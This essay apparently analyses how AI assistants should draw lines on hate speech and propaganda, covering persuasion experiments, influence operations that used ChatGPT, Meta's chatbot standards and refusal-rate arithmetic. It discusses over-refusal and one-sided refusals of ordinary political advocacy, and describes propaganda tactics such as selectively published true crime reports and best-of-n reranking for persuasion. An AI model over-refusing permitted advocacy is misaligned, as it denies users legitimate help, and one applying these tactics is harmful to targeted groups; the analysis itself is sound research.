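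### How persuasive is AI-written propaganda?

Even early models could write persuasive propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

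Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers improved the instructions to GPT-3 and counted only the best of its three articles on each topic. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best articles by their survey scores, which a propagandist could not know in advance.

The largest experiments since then, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested conversations as well as articles. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements of opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message by the same model. So the message alone must have moved it by about seven points, which is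 the more relevant figure for a leaflet or a post. About two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Personalizing the messages had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The result weakens the fear that assistants will persuade people by tailoring propaganda to each of them. It is weaker evidence about tailoring to a community, since every participant spoke fluent English and lived in Britain. Kenyans told Benesch that messages in their mother tongue reached their hearts, but this experiment didn't vary the language.

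Giving people information was the most persuasive strategy. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more convincing.

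Neither experiment tested dehumanizing messages. Goldstein and colleagues used claims about foreign affairs, and Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions on policy. The 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories measured belief in the theories, not whether people regarded a group as less than human. A model that can change someone's mind about rail fares may or may not be able to make them despise a group of people. But if facts are as effective against a group as they are on policy, a propagandist could still get the most useful material from an assistant that refuses to write "vermin".

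### A propaganda site before and after AI

Survey experiments can't show how real propagandists use AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes to its operators. According to one note, the article took a critical tone towards American support for Ukraine.

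The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. They excluded the two slow months just before the switch because including them would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out that the operators had hired people or changed their plans at the same time.

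The study's claim that AI broadened the site's content is less secure. The researchers used a program to estimate how much of each article was about each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the article on topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article with a single topic and rises as the article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so articles mixed more topics on average. But a site could cover many more subjects without changing this number. Better evidence of broader coverage is that the operators began using mainstream articles, which they could now rewrite to fit their slant.

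The site also published more about crime. A classifier's average confidence that an article mentioned crime, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.61 in June to 0.83 in October. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine, but the switch to Fox News as a source may explain part of it. The published results don't show whether the crime articles singled out any group.

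In a survey, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But persuasion may not have been the main purpose of most articles. Wack and colleagues think the routine news made the site look genuine, so that it could pass off more than a dozen carefully invented stories. One said that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. An assistant that refused to write the yacht story could still have supplied the thousands of ordinary articles that made it believable.

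### How far did recent campaigns spread?

Most campaigns that OpenAI has exposed reached few people. OpenAI rates them on a six-level scale of how far they spread beyond their own accounts. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believed them. Few had risen above level 1 or 2, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. A Russian campaign built around a supposed expert institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, had modest reach, at the low end of level 3, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. In June, OpenAI had found no evidence that a campaign from China against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

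Two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 8, 2026) did better. The Russian one, which aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, was the first to reach level 5. Its operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering.

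AI had a fairly small part in this success. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and fakes made with AI were a minority of the work. The reports are unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* explains that OpenAI could not confirm all the claims in them, and that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. Public reactions are better evidence of reach. In May, for example, Bolivia's government had to deny a fake recording in which a water company employee said that La Paz was about to lose its supply.

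The Iranian campaign relied more on AI for its public texts. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles on the US-Iran conflict and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, and that one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. But Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

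The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI rated the articles level 4 and the comments level 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Fluent writing seems to have helped this campaign more than volume did. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, told NPR in a report republished by KJZZ that a few years ago an Iranian group would have struggled to write prose that legitimate outlets would accept.

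The published accounts don't describe dehumanizing language in either campaign. The closest example is a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. A description test might have stopped an assistant from writing such a script because of the insults, although the script was meant to discredit Ukrainians.

### A campaign made of acceptable texts

A propagandist can make readers fear an ethnic group without asking an assistant for anything that a dehumanization test forbids. Suppose a country has 10,000 convictions for assault in a year, and 500 of the offenders belong to a minority that makes up 5% of the population. The minority is no more violent than everyone else. A website could publish a true report of an assault by a member of the minority every weekday, about 260 a year, using just over half of the available cases. A regular reader would see hundreds of attacks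 by the minority and none by anyone else.

No single report presents anyone as less than human or urges readers to do anything. An assistant that judged each request separately would write all 260, and it should, because reporters, lawyers and researchers ask for the same kind of summary every day. Refusing to mention an offender's nationality would prevent this campaign, but it would also block a lot of honest work, including efforts to find out whether the courts treat the minority fairly.

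In *Threat and Remedy*, Rieger and Haim (2026) call material that stays just inside the rules "borderline content". They argue that it may make harmful talk seem normal as it accumulates, and that software detects it much less well than open hatred. Better detection wouldn't help with the crime reports, because no single report contains anything to detect.

An assistant with a memory of earlier conversations might notice that a user only asks about one nationality, but it couldn't tell a propagandist from a doctoral student. A careful operator could also divide the work among several accounts or companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different AI models at different stages.

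Refusing a single request works better when the user reveals the plan. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. DC Weekly's operators also told the model which slant they wanted, but people are entitled to slanted articles, and an assistant that refused because the site opposed aid for Ukraine would be applying a viewpoint test. The site was objectionable because its journalists didn't exist and its readers didn't know who ran it.

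### Acting on accounts instead

A company can look for that kind of deception across everything an account does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that concentrates on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic's rules on what it calls deceptive campaigns forbid customers to use Claude to run fake personas, media outlets or organizations that mislead the public about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. Customers also may not hide who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion, or spread it through outlets that only appear independent. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, restrict the account or close it.

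These rules don't refer to a campaign's position, so they apply equally to fake grassroots movements for and against open borders. They cover different cases from a test for dehumanization and incitement, as the table shows.

| Use | Test for dehumanization and incitement | Rules on deceptive campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| A party's leaflet, under its own name, calling migrants vermin | Refuse | Not covered |
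| True crime reports about one group, on a site posing as a local newspaper | Write | Covered |
| The same reports on a campaign group's own site | Write | Not covered |
| A hundred replies to racist posts, from invented citizens | Write | Covered |

Neither test rules out the third case. A company could try to cover it with another of Anthropic's rules, which bans "deceptive or misleading information" about a group, since a one-sided selection of true reports does mislead people. But most political campaigns select their facts, and a company that treated selection as disinformation would have to decide which side's selections were acceptable. It is probably better to leave this case to people who can publish the full figures.

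Unlike refusals, account bans usually come late, and banned operators can come back. Articles by the Iranian campaign's invented journalists appeared for more than a year, from July 2025 to October 2026. Both campaigns connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and the Russian operators did so although OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. After researchers and the BBC exposed DC Weekly, similar sites soon appeared under other names.

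A mistaken ban also does much more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the person loses an account rather than one draft. To find patterns of misuse, a company has to examine many customers' conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. These are reasons to reserve bans for clear deception and to offer an appeal. A refusal is a better response to a single degrading request because it is immediate and requires no investigation.

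### Do open-weight models make refusal pointless?

A propagandist whom ChatGPT refuses can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's supervision or an account that a company could close. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, draft at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation, and a second model selected the reply it predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved.

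The experiment makes the method look somewhat easier than it was. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with survey participants. A propagandist working only with open models would need substitutes for both GPT-4o and those conversations. That would hinder an amateur but probably not a government, and open models have improved since the experiment.

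Operators' behavior suggests that refusal still has some value. The Russians in OpenAI's October report could have used an open model and left no record with an American company. Instead, they disguised their location to use ChatGPT, and Linvill thinks their use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. OpenAI can't count the campaigns that used open models, so its reports can't show how common this carelessness is.

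The objection is strongest against the claim that refusals will stop states or organized movements, which have other ways to get text written. It is weaker for someone who wants a leaflet tonight and won't install a model to write it, though nobody seems to have measured how many such people give up. The objection also doesn't affect a company's reason for refusing to take part, just as a printer may turn down a pamphlet calling a minority vermin while knowing that another shop will print it.

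### Can assistants help people answer hate?

The Dangerous Speech Project would rather see people answer dangerous speech than suppress it, and an assistant can also help them answer it. Cathy Buerger, the Project's research director, studied this kind of help with Obermaier and other colleagues. Their paper, *The role of AI in Counterspeech*, points out that many people who see hate online say nothing because they lack time, fear a backlash or don't know what would work. An assistant could help them decide whether to reply, suggest wording and prepare them for the reaction.

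A reply to a post that calls refugees parasites may have to quote the post, so helping users write such replies depends on the exemption for text that quotes dehumanizing language to condemn it. The rule against dehumanization should still apply to the user's own words, so the assistant could help a user call the post's author a racist but not a cockroach.

Trials of counterspeech have had mixed results, and few involved an assistant. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (2021), Dominik Hangartner and colleagues studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that asked for empathy for the people targeted led users to delete slightly more of their hateful posts and write slightly fewer new ones. Jokes and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

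Dominik Bär and colleagues tested AI-written replies on 2,664 users for *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024). A standard warning about consequences reduced hateful posting, but replies that a language model tailored to each post did not, and may have made matters worse. The two trials also had conflicting results for warnings, so it would be premature to recommend one style of reply.

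In both trials, the researchers chose or generated the replies, whereas an assistant would be helping a person who wants to speak. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, describes a closer case, in which an AI model suggested more considerate wording to Americans arguing about gun control, who could ignore it. By the participants' own account, the suggestions improved the conversations, and they did not change participants' views on policy. But these people disagreed about a law, which is very different from facing a post that calls your family vermin.

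Obermaier and colleagues warn that readers may find AI-written counterspeech impersonal or manipulative, and that automated replies could flood a discussion. Rieger and Haim conclude that AI should supply facts and support while people keep control of what they say. This is consistent with Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns. An anti-racist group may use Claude to help its members write replies under their own names, but if the group posts them under a hundred fake identities, Anthropic can close its account, as it could for a propagandist who did the same.

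## Would the new lines make refusals look less partisan, and what would they let through?

An ordinary user who wants help with one op-ed will never run into the rules on fake accounts, so whether an assistant seems partisan to that user depends mainly on its rule on hate speech. If a company replaced a viewpoint-based rule with a ban on dehumanization and incitement, some refusals that burden one side would disappear, and a few new ones would burden the other. The assistant would also write some ugly texts that it used to refuse.

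### Eight requests under three tests

The table applies each test to four requests from the right and four from the left. Its viewpoint test is deliberately one-sided, in that the assistant refuses any text that opposes the claims or interests of groups the company considers disadvantaged. The dehumanization test protects all groups, including political ones, from comparisons with vermin and disease. The last column shows what happens if the company drops the viewpoint test and adopts the other two together.

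| Request | Side | Viewpoint | Dehumanization | Incitement | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed for keeping transgender girls out of girls' sports | Right | Refuse | Write | Write | Refusal disappears |
| Op-ed for racial preferences in university admissions | Left | Write | Write | Write | No change |
| Leaflet calling illegal immigrants vermin | Right | Refuse | Refuse | Write | Refusal stays |
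| Leaflet calling Trump voters a cancer | Left | Write | Refuse | Write | New refusal |
| Post urging neighbours to burn down an asylum hostel | Far right | Refuse | Write | Refuse | Refusal stays |
| Post urging tenants to burn down their landlord's house | Far left | Write | Write | Refuse | New refusal |
| Essay arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people | Far right | Refuse | Write | Write | Refusal disappears |
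| Essay arguing that white people are crueller by nature than others | Far left | Write | Write | Write | No change |

Under the viewpoint test, the assistant refuses four requests, all from the right. Under the other two tests together, it also refuses four, two from each side. That balance is partly artificial, because the table gives every request a counterpart and real users don't send requests in matched pairs.

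Refusing the post about the landlord would not be new in practice, since AI companies already forbid help with violence. Refusing the leaflet about Trump voters would be new at any company whose hate rule covers only traits such as race and religion. If the company also left political groups out of its new rule, the assistant would write that leaflet, and the count would be two refusals for the right and one for the left.

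The op-ed on girls' sports matters most to the complaint about partisanship, because it makes a mainstream argument that many people might want help with. Gemini's list of hateful senators included one who had cosponsored a bill on the subject. A company could instead keep its viewpoint test and apply it literally to both sides, treating any argument for unequal treatment by race or sex as hateful. The assistant would then also refuse the op-ed for racial preferences. That would be more equal, but users on both sides would lose help with an ordinary political argument.

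A test based on how people are described also lets the assistant help with part of a request, for example by writing the leaflet against illegal immigration without the word "vermin". A viewpoint test wouldn't allow this, because it forbids the argument itself.

### How much of the gap would disappear?

Suppose two political sides, X and Y, send an assistant two kinds of request, policy advocacy and dehumanizing text. All the numbers here are invented. Of X's requests, 90% are advocacy and 10% are dehumanizing. For Y, the shares are 95% and 5%. Under the old line, the assistant refuses 10% of X's advocacy but only 2% of Y's, and 90% of dehumanizing text from either side. Each side's overall refusal rate is:

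refusal rate = (share of advocacy × refusal rate for advocacy) + (share of dehumanizing text × refusal rate for dehumanizing text)

For X, this is 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18%. For Y, it is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.4%. The gap is 11.6 percentage points.

Part of the gap is unequal treatment, because the assistant refuses X's advocacy more often than Y's. The rest is unequal burden, because X asks for dehumanizing text more often. To separate them, one can hold the mix of requests at the average of the two sides and let only the refusal rates differ, then do the reverse:

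treatment = 0.925 × (10% − 2%) = 7.4 points

burden = (0.90 − 0.95) × 6% + (0.10 − 0.05) × 90% = 4.2 points

The 0.925 is the average share of advocacy, and the 6% is the average refusal rate for it. Dehumanizing text adds nothing to the treatment part because the assistant refuses it equally often for both sides. Using X's mix of requests instead of the average would attribute 7.2 points to unequal treatment and 4.4 to the difference in mix, and using Y's would give 7.6 and 4.0. Unequal treatment accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap in each case.

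Now suppose the company adopts a new line, and the assistant refuses 1% of advocacy and 90% of dehumanizing text from both sides.

| | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| X's refusal rate | 18% | 9.9% |
| Y's refusal rate | 6.4% | 5.45% |
| Gap | 11.6 points | 4.45 points |
| Gap from unequal treatment | 7.4 points | 0 |
| Gap from unequal burden | 4.2 points | 4.45 points |

The gap shrinks by more than half, and all that remains is burden. The burden grows slightly because the assistant used to refuse advocacy often, and X avoided a few of those refusals by sending less advocacy than Y. Users on side X who only want help with policy arguments see a larger improvement than the overall figures show. Their refusal rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the same as their opponents' rate.

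This result assumes that the assistant applies the new line evenly, but models recognize abuse of some groups more readily than others. Suppose the assistant mistook enough of X's metaphors for dehumanization to refuse 5% of X's advocacy, while still refusing 1% of Y's. X's refusal rate would be 13.5% and the gap would be 8.05 points, with 3.7 of those points due to unequal treatment. That is half of the original unfairness, even though the new rule doesn't mention any political position.

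### Why critics might still call it partisan

Even if the assistant applied the new line perfectly, X's supporters would get refusals nearly twice as often as Y's. Someone who counted refusals without knowing what people had asked for would think the assistant was biased.

Social media companies have faced the same problem with misinformation. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Conservatives were much more likely to be suspended, but they also shared more links to low-quality news sites. A neutral rule could therefore have produced a gap in suspensions. The study doesn't prove that Twitter's enforcement was neutral, since bias and the difference in sharing could both have contributed.

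Such a gap can remain even when users judge posts instead of the company. On X, Community Notes lets users flag misleading posts, and a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that these notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. A politically mixed panel might likewise approve a rule on dehumanization that burdens one party more than the other.

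Critics have a better argument when they object to the category itself. JD Vance had blamed political bias for the disparities in moderation, and Reason, reporting on the Twitter study, anticipated the reply that people disagree about what counts as misinformation. People also disagree about which groups a rule on dehumanization should protect. In the invented example, suppose that the rule doesn't protect political groups, and that 5% of Y's requests, counted as advocacy so far, call X's voters vermin. If the company extended the rule to political groups, 10% of Y's requests would count as dehumanizing and Y's refusal rate would rise to 9.9%, the same as X's, so the whole gap would have come from the company's choice of groups.

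Calling a gap "burden" therefore doesn't settle whether it is fair. But a company shouldn't choose its protected groups to make refusal totals match, because it could refuse harmless requests from one side to balance harmful ones from the other. It should choose them by how dangerous the language aimed at them is, and publish refusal rates for each kind of request so critics can see whether the assistant treats ordinary advocacy equally.

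Partisans may also disagree about how strict the rule should be. Solomon and colleagues found that the parties broadly agreed about which posts were worse but differed most, by 24.9 percentage points, over removing dehumanizing ones. Many Republicans might therefore find a ban on dehumanizing language too strict, even though they agreed it was worse than incivility.

Nobody seems to have published how often each side asks assistants for dehumanizing text, so we don't know how many refusals each side would get under the new lines. Solomon and colleagues cite research suggesting that Republican politicians and voters commonly use dehumanizing language and Democrats don't, but that research is about how people talk, not what they ask an assistant to write.

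### What Meta let its chatbots write

Meta has already tried a line between demeaning and dehumanizing language. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed the company's internal standards for its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Their examples of acceptable responses included a paragraph arguing that black people are "dumber than white people".

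Dehumanizing people on the same basis was unacceptable. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* gives the example of calling them "brainless monkeys". Mediaite's *Meta Updates AI After Bombshell Report Reveals ‘Sensual’ Chats with Kids* quotes Meta's two sample answers. Both say that black people are dumber, cite average IQ scores and conclude, "That's a fact." The unacceptable answer adds one sentence about monkeys.

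Meta sorted the two answers correctly under the definitions of demeaning and dehumanizing language. Most people would still be appalled by the answer it deemed acceptable, and deleting the sentence about monkeys does little to reassure a black reader. A company can therefore apply a ban on dehumanization exactly as written and still produce racist propaganda.

The acceptable answer is also badly reasoned. A difference in average scores doesn't describe any particular person or explain why the averages differ, yet the answer presents a judgement on a whole race as fact. An assistant could report the scores, explain what they don't show and decline to call anyone "dumber", on grounds of accuracy rather than hate. Meta's standards did require the chatbot to label some false content as untrue, but the sample answer has no such label.

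Under the standards, acceptable responses weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and we can't tell from the document how often Meta's chatbots wrote such paragraphs. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters flagged. Meta didn't comment on the race example or release the updated document.

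Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling content and producing it itself. A platform can defend a demeaning post as the user's own speech, but that defence is weaker for Meta's rule because the company's product writes the paragraph, chooses the evidence and adds "That's a fact."

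### The dignity objection

The most developed argument against such a narrow rule is in *Dignity and Defamation*, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron based on three lectures from 2009. He defends hate speech laws as a way to protect dignity, meaning a person's "basic social standing" as an equal member of society. He argues that people need to go about their lives confident that others will treat them as equals. A racist poster undermines that confidence, and it also shows other racists that they are not alone.

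This is different from protecting people from offence. Waldron would let a newspaper mock Islam or its prophet, however much that upset Muslims, but not deny Muslims' standing as citizens. He thinks a well-drafted law would rightly forbid publishing the claim that all Muslims are terrorists. A rule against dehumanization and incitement would allow that claim, because calling people terrorists doesn't deny that they are human or urge anyone to attack them.

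The two new tests would also allow signs such as "No blacks allowed" or "Christians only". Waldron thinks such signs degrade people even apart from the discrimination they announce. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organization in the United States, campaigned in its early days against both the signs and the refusal to serve Jews. A company that adopts the two tests but, like OpenAI, wants its assistant to leave "no white people" out of a roommate ad would need a separate rule on discriminatory notices.

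Waldron is mainly concerned with speech that people print, post or otherwise make a lasting part of their surroundings. An answer that one user reads in private doesn't change what a minority family sees on its way to school. The objection is therefore stronger against drafting a leaflet than against answering a question, although the assistant often can't tell what the user will do with the text. But if protecting dignity can justify laws that fine or imprison people, it can more easily justify an assistant declining to write a paragraph.

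Some critics doubt the argument even when it is used to justify laws. A review of Waldron's later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that he never makes clear why harm to dignity should be the law's central concern. In *Words That Harm*, Bousquet defends the approach but accepts that its supporters must show both that hate speech can erode people's dignity and that regulation can protect it. An AI company would have the harder task of showing that refusing to draft a text protects anyone's standing when the user can write it without help.

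### The free-expression reply

Waldron's main opponent is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a fair democracy gives each citizen "not just a vote but a voice". If a majority passed a law against racial discrimination in housing, for example, Dworkin thought the state could fairly enforce it against racists only when they had been free to argue against it, however vile their arguments. On his view, a ban on hate speech would therefore make the laws that protect minorities less fair to enforce.

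Waldron replies that Britain bans incitement to racial hatred, yet few people would say that British landlords may ignore the law against discrimination. Dworkin conceded that Britain was entitled to enforce such laws and that the loss of legitimacy was a matter of degree. If so, Waldron argues, it also matters how much speech a ban covers. Someone who thinks minorities don't deserve protection could express this in four ways:

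1. Reject the principle that governments owe everyone equal concern.
2. Set out a theory that some races are inferior.
3. Say that the people whom the law protects are no better than animals.
4. Compare them to animals that people exterminate, such as rats or cockroaches.

Waldron thinks hate speech laws would almost certainly restrict the last of these and quite likely the comparison with animals. They might restrict some versions of the racial theory, depending on how hatefully the speaker expressed it. A law that covered only the worst abuse might do very little damage to democratic legitimacy, while a law against all four would do more.

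The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Under a dehumanization test, an assistant would refuse the two comparisons with animals and allow the rest, and Waldron thinks a ban on roughly that kind of speech does democracy the least harm. The main disagreement is over texts like Meta's "dumber" paragraph, which states a theory of inferiority in insulting words. Under Waldron's approach, a law could allow a sober essay on the same subject but restrict that paragraph. An assistant could likewise discuss research on group differences without writing insults, but this would add a test for demeaning language, and people disagree more about whether a text's tone is demeaning than about whether it compares people to vermin.

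Like other arguments against censorship, Dworkin's is also weaker against a company whose assistant declines to write something than against a state.

Another reply, Lepoutre's *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, accepts that hate speech damages dignity but argues that answering it is a better way to block the harm than banning it. That gives an assistant good reason to help people write rebuttals but little reason to write the original attack, since without the attack there would be nothing to rebut.

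The most serious problem with a dignity test is that it could bring back the partisan line the company was trying to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* warns that a dignity-based definition may make it harder to tell hate speech from contentious political speech. For example, a transgender girl may feel that a ban from girls' sports denies her equal standing, and a girl who loses a race to her may feel the same about the lack of a ban.

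Waldron tries to avoid this by limiting restrictions to settled questions, such as whether the races are equal. His example of an unsettled question comes from Canada. In 1997 Hugh Owens, a prison officer, advertised a bumper sticker that gave what he believed to be the Christian message on homosexuality. A board of inquiry ordered him and the newspaper to pay $1,500 to three gay men who had complained. An appeals court reversed the decision, partly because Canada had been in the middle of a national debate about gay people's legal rights. Waldron agrees with the court, but he thinks Owens might well have deserved a penalty for a sticker like one in Australia, which said that under God's law the only right gay people have is "the right to die".

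The distinction is sensible, but someone has to decide which debates are over. Waldron admits this is delicate and says he wouldn't like to see anyone use the idea to end debate about socialism. In a democracy, courts and legislatures can make that decision in public and change it later. If an AI company made it, people on the losing side would reasonably suspect that its staff had declared their own opinions settled.

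### Holocaust denial and legal discrimination

An assistant with only the two new tests would write a calm essay claiming that the Nazis had no gas chambers, because such an essay neither calls Jews less than human nor urges anyone to attack them. A defender of dignity could object that the essay attacks Jews' standing as honest citizens by implying that survivors lied and that Jews invented a genocide for their own benefit. Some countries have punished Holocaust denial as hate speech. A defender of free expression would reply that the best answer to denial is the historical record, and that students need to know what deniers say to refute it.

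A company can meet most of both concerns without stretching its hate rule, by refusing to present Holocaust denial as true because it is false. The assistant can explain the deniers' claims and the evidence against them, and decline to write a leaflet that asserts them. It should treat a leaflet denying Stalin's famines or the Armenian genocide the same way. Adding a disclaimer wouldn't be enough, since a user can delete it before printing. This approach works for the Holocaust because the evidence is overwhelming, but it would work badly for disputed history, where a company could suppress a minority view by calling it false.

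Requiring accuracy doesn't rule out calls for legal discrimination, because they are proposals rather than claims of fact. Suppose a user wants a speech supporting a law that would bar Muslims from voting. The speech can be polite, accurate and free of any call for violence, so both new tests allow it. The dignity objection is strongest here, because the law would directly take away people's equal citizenship. Dworkin's reply is also strong, because the speech is an argument about what the law should be, the kind of speech a democracy has most reason to protect.

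A company could publish a short, closed list of rights and have its assistant refuse to help anyone argue for taking them away from a race or religion. The list might include the right to vote, citizenship and freedom from internment, the last of which would cover OpenAI's example of putting Christians into camps. A general ban on advocating discrimination would be the wrong solution, because it would bring back the refusals that started the complaint.

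That rule would still be based on viewpoint, and the company should admit it. But it would protect Christians and Muslims alike, and affect few arguments that any mainstream party makes. A company that wanted no position test at all must accept that its assistant will write the speech against Muslim voters. The new tests are meant to ignore conclusions, so calling that outcome a mistake in applying them would be misleading.

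### Has anyone compared these lines?

No published experiment appears to have compared a viewpoint-based line with a ban on dehumanization and incitement in an assistant that drafts text. The closest study, *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), tested whether models would follow a new moderation policy. It asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which of 500 social media posts to remove. With no policy, Llama removed 74.6% and Mistral 82.8%. It then told them to remove only posts that explicitly dehumanized people based on protected characteristics.

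Under the new policy, Llama reversed 50.9% of its original removals and Mistral reversed 73.4%. The remaining removals probably overstate how often the models failed to follow the policy, because the researchers counted all of them as failures, even though the new policy may also have forbidden some of those posts. The results are clearer for posts labelled as merely offensive, which the policy required the models to leave up. Llama still removed 33% of those it had first removed, and Mistral 18%. Training on 1,500 examples improved Llama's results somewhat but made Mistral's worse.

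So a company that rewrites its hate rule can't assume that its assistant will follow the new version. Larger and newer models may adapt better. The study also didn't compare political sides. And a model that removes a post might still write a similar one.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave three models different definitions of hate speech. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced the amount of hate speech the models missed and sometimes reduced false alarms. The effect varied between models, so results from one assistant may not apply to another.

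### An experiment that would compare them

Researchers could give several assistants the same requests under four sets of instructions: a viewpoint-based line, a ban on dehumanization and incitement, the same ban plus a rule against demeaning language, and no rule on hate. The rest of the instructions should stay the same, including rules on accuracy and election advice. Each line would need several wordings, because *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that a change in style alone could shift accuracy on hate by about five percentage points. Where possible, they should also train a separate version of a model on each line, since instructions may not override what a model learned earlier.

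The main set of requests would be political pairs, each with an ordinary policy argument, a demeaning text, a dehumanizing text and a call for violence. The researchers could draw the topics from news headlines across the political spectrum, as Greene and Shapiro did. People from both parties should check that the two halves of each pair are equally harsh.

The halves should also name groups equally often. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models sometimes refused a harmless request to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Refusals were most common on a dataset with many group names, reaching 32.5% for one model. If the conservative requests named more groups, the names alone might cause extra refusals. The set should also include quotations, fiction and reclaimed slurs, because *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) concludes that a definition can't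 give a model the judgement about context that such language requires.

The researchers would run each request many times and count full refusals, partial refusals and drafts that argue the wrong side. They would also need to compare the two responses in each pair, not just grade them separately. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), two AI graders that could otherwise tell biased responses from unbiased ones rated most refusals as unbiased, because they saw one response at a time and couldn't tell which group got more refusals.

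A model's overall refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses less often can be less even-handed. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test on international conflicts, GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of prompts, but only 3.8% of its pairs had a full refusal on just one side. Qwen3.5-397B fully refused 10.6% of prompts, but 12.2% of its pairs had a full refusal on just one side.

The number of requests depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about:

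*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

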